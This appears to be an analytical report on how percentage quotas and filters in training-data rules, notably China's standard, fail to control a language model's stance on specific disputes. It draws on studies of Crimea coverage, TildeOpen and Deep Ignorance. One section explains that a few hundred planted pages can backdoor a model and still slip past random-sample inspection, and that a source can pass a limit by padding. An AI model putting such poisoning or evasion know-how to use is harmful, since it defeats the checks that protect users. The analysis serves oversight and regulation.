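A percentage limit can control a model's stance on a dispute only if it is measured against the documents about that dispute. China's 5% limit applies to each source, and its pass rates for training data apply to the whole corpus. A provider can meet all of these requirements while the balance of text on a particular dispute shifts far in either direction.

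### Flagged pages within the limit

The news site in the earlier example passes the 5% limit with 40,000 prohibited pages out of 1 million. If those pages cover hundreds of subjects, they may have little effect. But if they all support the same side of one border dispute, and the rest of the corpus has only 10,000 pages on that dispute, they make up 80% of the pages about it in the training data.

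Providers must also filter prohibited pages out of sources that meet the limit, so the outcome depends more on the filter than on the limit. A filter that catches 90% of the 40,000 pages leaves 4,000, or 29% of the remaining pages on the dispute. A filter that catches half leaves 20,000, or 67%.

A publisher can also meet the limit without deleting any prohibited pages. A site with 40,000 prohibited pages out of 500,000 fails at 8%. If it adds 300,000 weather reports, the rate falls to 5% and the site passes.

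Small samples make the limit even less reliable. Suppose 8% of the site's pages are prohibited, so it should fail. A provider that checks 100 random pages will still find five or fewer prohibited ones about 18% of the time and wrongly accept the site. This would almost never happen with 1,000 pages, but the Chinese standard sets no sample size for testing a source.

### What a random sample finds

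If a fraction *p* of a corpus consists of planted pages, the chance that a random sample of *n* pages contains at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a corpus of 100 million pages contains 250 planted pages, about the number that gave models a backdoor in Souly's experiments, then *p* is 0.0000025, and a sample of 4,000 pages has about a 1% chance of including at least one of them. To have a 95% chance, inspectors would have to read about 1.2 million pages.

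Finding a planted page in the manual check wouldn't make the corpus fail, because that check allows 160 prohibited items in 4,000. The software check covers 10% of the corpus, so it would include about 25 of the planted pages. Even if the software flagged all 25, they would make up 0.00025% of the pages checked, far below the 2% limit.

Random sampling works well for estimating a pass rate, but not for finding something rare. A random sample of 4,000 can estimate a 4% share to within about 0.6 percentage points, however large the corpus is.

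### Filters that remove more of one side

Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents has 600 that favour the government's account of a strike and 400 that favour the union's. If a filter removes 300 of the pro-union documents, the pro-government share of the documents that take a side rises from 60% to 86% (600 of 700). The filter has removed only 0.0003% of the documents in the corpus.

If a model matches the shares in its corpus, its answers could change by more or less than this, depending on the decoding settings. At a temperature of 0.5, the government's account would rise from 69% of answers to 97%.

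If a filter keeps a fraction *k_A* of the documents on side A and *k_B* of those on side B, the ratio between the sides changes as follows:

$$\frac{A_{\text{after}}}{B_{\text{after}}} = \frac{k_A}{k_B} \times \frac{A_{\text{before}}}{B_{\text{before}}}$$

A limit on the total amount of unwanted text doesn't control the ratio between the two accounts, which goes from 1.5 to 6 in the example. A filter that removed 90% of the text on each side would leave the ratio at 1.5, but the model would then see each account a tenth as often and might learn neither.

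Rules unrelated to politics can also remove more of one side's text. In CSET's translation, the Chinese standard bars providers from collecting pages whose owners forbid it in robots.txt, the file that gives instructions to web crawlers. Li and colleagues found that independent outlets have blocked crawlers more often than government-controlled ones, so following this rule can leave a corpus with a larger share of government-controlled news.

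### Why minimum shares are unpredictable

A minimum share for domestic or minority-language text brings in whatever that text contains. In the WorldStateMedia dataset, Li and colleagues found that state media supply 7.0% of web pages in both Hausa and Latin-script Serbian. Government-controlled outlets account for 95.5% of the Serbian state media pages but 2.7% of the Hausa ones. In Scottish Gaelic, state media supply 6.4% of pages, all from independent broadcasters.

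Using equal amounts of text from two countries doesn't balance the coverage of each dispute between them. Li and colleagues extracted factual statements from Russian- and Ukrainian-language articles by each country's state-controlled outlets. The totals were almost equal, at 432,329 Russian and 428,557 Ukrainian, but the balance varied widely among topics related to Crimea.

| Topic | Share from Russian outlets | Share from Ukrainian outlets |
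|---|---|---|
| Bridge from Russia to Crimea | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| 2014 referendum | 64.6% | 35.4% |
| Canal water supply | 35.3% | 64.7% |
| Representative body of the Crimean Tatars | 31.9% | 68.1% |

This collection would nearly meet a quota for equal amounts of text from the two countries, but one side dominates each of these topics.

A model adapted to a country's language may not favour that country's position either. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B and three versions that other developers had fine-tuned for Ukrainian or Russian use. They gave each model ten disputes about the war and Ukrainian history, such as whether Ukraine has a "Nazi regime", and asked it to divide 100% between a position they considered factual and a Kremlin narrative. The table shows the average percentage given to the factual position when the prompts were in Russian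 and asked for a detailed analysis.

| Model | Adapted for | Factual position |
|---|---|---|
| Lapa | Ukrainian | 50.5% |
| Gemma 3 | No particular country | 70% |
| MamayLM | Ukrainian | 77.5% |
| Saiga | Russian | 78% |

One of the two Ukrainian-oriented models scored higher than the original, and the other scored lower. MamayLM's lead over the four-model average disappeared when the prompts were short and conversational.

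Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Saiga's Russian training data may have contained many rebuttals of Kremlin claims, while Lapa's may have been mostly literature and everyday Ukrainian, but they didn't examine either dataset. Their study also concerns fine-tuning, so it can't show what a minimum share in pretraining would do. It is still a good reason not to infer a model's stance from the language of its data.

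Developers often increase a language's share by repeating its text. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Its developers at the Latvian company Tilde repeated their 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian an average of 2.35 times. Repetition increases how often every claim in the Latvian text appears in training, but it doesn't change the balance between opposing claims.

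Minimum shares make more sense for improving a model's command of a language than for controlling its stances. TildeOpen made fewer than one mistake per 100 words in Latvian, compared with almost ten for Gemma 2, though TildeOpen's tokenizer and training schedule may also have helped. A minimum share could influence a stance more predictably if it applied to one side of a named dispute, but regulators would then need a separate rule for every dispute.

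### What quotas do well

Percentage limits are easy to check because an inspector doesn't have to understand how the model learns. A provider knows in advance what the inspector will count, and a second inspector can repeat the count. Under the Chinese standard's suggested method, the assessor samples at least 10% of the provider's records of source checks and verifies the percentage in each. Data attribution doesn't allow a comparable check, since its methods often disagree about which documents mattered.

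Limiting the percentage of prohibited pages on each site also reduces the damage from an imperfect filter. Suppose a filter misses 10% of prohibited pages. If 60% of a site's 1 million pages are prohibited, 60,000 of them get through. If the rules exclude every site where more than 5% of pages are prohibited, a site of the same size can contribute at most 5,000.

The standard also combines the percentage limits with filters and output tests. Output tests may catch problems that the data checks missed. The suggested methods include a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and test questions updated monthly.

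Percentage limits suit properties that are spread across many documents and subjects, such as abusive language. If a developer cuts abusive text from 4% of a corpus to 1%, the model is trained on much less of it overall, whatever topics it concerned. This may not always make the finished model better behaved.

### When keeping some toxic text helps

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% of the training data. Before post-training, models trained on more 4chan text generally produced more toxic output. On a scale from 0 to 100, the toxicity score was 41.4 with no 4chan text and 49.5 with 10%.

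After post-training, the models with some 4chan text were less toxic than the model with none.

| Share of 4chan text | After supervised fine-tuning | After direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

The difference was small after supervised fine-tuning but large after preference optimisation. A 5% limit on toxic text would have ruled out the shares that gave the best results in this experiment.

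Li and colleagues think that training on more toxic text helps a model form a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later training can suppress with fewer side effects. To support this, they showed that simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of a model trained with 25% 4chan text than from that of the clean model. They also reduced toxicity by adjusting this activity directly as the models generated text. A weak adjustment lowered the toxicity score to 36.3 in the clean model and 16.3 in the model with 10% 4chan text, while reducing general language ability by almost the same amount in both.

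The experiment used small models trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, and the toxic text came from a single forum, so the best percentage for a commercial model could be very different. A model pretrained on some propaganda might also be easier to train to recognise and reject it, but this is a guess because the experiment didn't test stances.

### Removing knowledge

Filtering has worked better against specific technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, after removing text related to biological weapons from some versions of the data. Their stronger filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist.

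The filtered models scored at about chance on one test of the unwanted knowledge, with no visible loss of general ability. After 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, meant to restore that knowledge, they still had less of it than the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after pretraining failed much sooner.

The 8.42% was a result of the filter, not a target. O'Brien and colleagues chose a subject and removed whatever the filter found, including a lot of harmless text. In the last stage of training, a classifier judged nearly half of the documents the blocklist caught to be acceptable. A developer who filtered a political dispute the same way would probably remove most of the text on both sides.

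The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so a chatbot with web search could repeat a claim that its developer had removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues also had a language model rewrite scientific documents to contain errors, but training on these documents was no better than filtering alone and often increased the models' scores on tests of the unwanted knowledge.

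Filtering appears to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) similarly distinguishes filtering for dangerous capabilities from filtering for a model's character.

Some stances depend on far less text than others. A false story about a little-known laboratory may depend on a few hundred pages, and deleting them could remove it. A general preference for lower taxes probably comes from a vast range of text. A model may also reach the same position by combining ideas from the remaining documents. Similarly, *Beyond Safe Data* argues that models can produce unsafe behaviour from entirely safe pretraining data.

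Adding text may then work better than removing it, as it did when Tice and colleagues added examples of well-behaved AI. They suggest that developers might add good examples and remove only especially harmful text.

### How TildeOpen filtered Russian text

*TildeOpen LLM* describes removing whole topics from Russian training text. Blocking sanctioned and other disinformation websites had still left anti-Ukrainian propaganda and strong hostility to the West in the text. The developers then sorted the Russian text into 200 topics with a statistical method that groups documents by the words that tend to occur together. They removed the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents.

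The developers justify this by pointing to Russian law. People who publicly oppose the war can face up to 15 years in prison, and the law also restricts what they may publish about LGBT rights. Russian web text on these subjects is therefore likely to be one-sided because of censorship, whatever people in Russia think. The developers argue that writers in the other languages in their corpus can express a range of views.

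That contrast is too simple, because the corpus also includes Hungarian and Turkish. In WorldStateMedia, government-controlled outlets supply all of Hungary's non-English state media pages and 93.5% of Turkey's. Private outlets in both countries may publish other views, but Russian journalists in exile do too, and the topic filter would remove their articles along with the Kremlin's.

A topic filter removes text regardless of which side it supports, so it may leave the model with little Russian text on the war. The model's answers in Russian would then depend more on what it learned in other languages, and how much of that transfers is hard to predict. The developers acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural nuance, for example from forum discussions.

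Nobody knows whether the filter worked. Training a second model for comparison would have cost too much, and the developers hadn't tested the model for political bias. They warn that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda.

### Measuring the balance on each topic

Before training, a developer could instead make a list of disputes and count the documents on each side. Random sampling wouldn't work, because if 1,000 documents out of 100 million concern a dispute, a sample of 4,000 will usually contain none of them. The developer would have to search for relevant documents, then label which side each one takes.

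Labels based on questions about specific wording can be easier for human reviewers to check than a general score for bias. Li and colleagues used 19 yes-or-no questions to distinguish Russian from Ukrainian reporting on Crimea. One of the most useful was whether an article described Crimea as part of Russia.

Errors in labelling can still distort the result. Suppose 600 documents take one side and 400 the other, and a classifier finds 90% of the first group but only 60% of the second. The measured split will be 69 to 31 instead of 60 to 40. This is a particular risk when the documents are in different languages. NATO StratCom COE's *Understanding LLM Performance Gaps* warns that tools for detecting stances don't perform equally well in English, Russian and the Baltic languages.

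For fine-tuning data, instead of labelling documents, developers might try to predict each document's effect on the model. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used such predictions to edit ordinary chat data. In a multiple-choice test, this method added the least misbehaviour in four models, though an ordinary classifier did equally well on one of them. The method hasn't been tested on political stances or pretraining.

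### Tracking sources and copied text

If someone discovers an influence campaign after training, records of where each document came from let the developer find the campaign's pages, check how often the model was trained on them and leave them out of the next model. The Chinese standard requires collection records for text that providers gather themselves, and an assessor should check at least 1,000 items for details such as the time and source.

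Records of web addresses miss text that other sites have copied. In Waight's study of Chinese state media, only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so developers would also need to compare the text itself with a collection of known articles. WorldStateMedia could supply articles in 114 languages, but this kind of matching wouldn't find a story that someone had fully rewritten or translated.

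A percentage limit also needs to count repeated articles. WorldStateMedia has 118 million articles, but only 58 million remain after duplicates across web crawls are removed. A developer who trains on all the crawls without removing duplicates would show the model each article about twice on average.

### Disclosure and output audits

Disclosure would let outsiders check some of this, but developers usually say little about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they tested the result. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists pretraining filters for duplicates, sexual content and personal data but gives no amounts. For contested claims, it would help if developers published the number of documents on each side before and after filtering,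 by language.

Testing the finished model is the most direct check, because the results include the effects of post-training. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes a test in which the Institute of the Estonian Language asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages. The questions cover 14 Russian propaganda narratives and use neutral, biased and manipulative wording. The models couldn't search the web, so the test measures what they learned in training.

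Anthropic's Claude models ranked highest, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. The grader was also a Claude model, which could have favoured its own family, although experts at Propastop, an Estonian group that tracks disinformation, validated its grading. The Institute of the Estonian Language links to the data and methods on its test website, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, so others can check the results.

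Audits like this can find a stance without showing where it came from, and they can miss one if they use a single style of prompt. When Kamińska and Klynina asked the original Gemma model in Russian for a detailed analysis, it gave 35% to the position that Ukrainians are a distinct nation. When they asked for a short answer, it gave 75%. It gave the lower figure even though it had written in the detailed answer that the evidence for a distinct nation was stronger.

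### Who decides what balance is right

Developers could leave the balance of views as it is on the web. This spares them from choosing sides, but it gives more weight to whoever publishes most. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English-language articles from Russian state-controlled outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the factual statements.

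Giving each side equal space would correct for one side having more text. This seems reasonable for a question such as whether childcare should be free, but it would be a mistake for a factual question. The disputes Kamińska and Klynina cover include whether Russian forces killed civilians in Bucha, and equal space would require as much text denying the killings as reporting them.

Others would follow the evidence. Kamińska and Klynina treat one position on each dispute as factual, based on international recognition and academic research. This works well for Bucha, but some of the other disputes they cover mix facts with political judgements, such as whether a government is legitimate. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about these judgements.

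Governments can also decide what to prohibit. China's list of prohibited content includes material that harms the country's image, so a provider can follow the rules and still end up with a corpus that favours the government. Tilde's developers took nearly the opposite view, that text shaped by state censorship shouldn't determine what a model learns. But their choice of which subjects to remove, and from which language, was also political.

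A single percentage can't settle these disagreements, because the right balance depends on the kind of claim. A model's answer about whether a massacre happened should follow the evidence, even if most of the available text denies the massacre. Disputes over childcare or taxes have no correct ratio, and whoever sets one should say which disputes it covers and why, so that people who disagree can challenge it.
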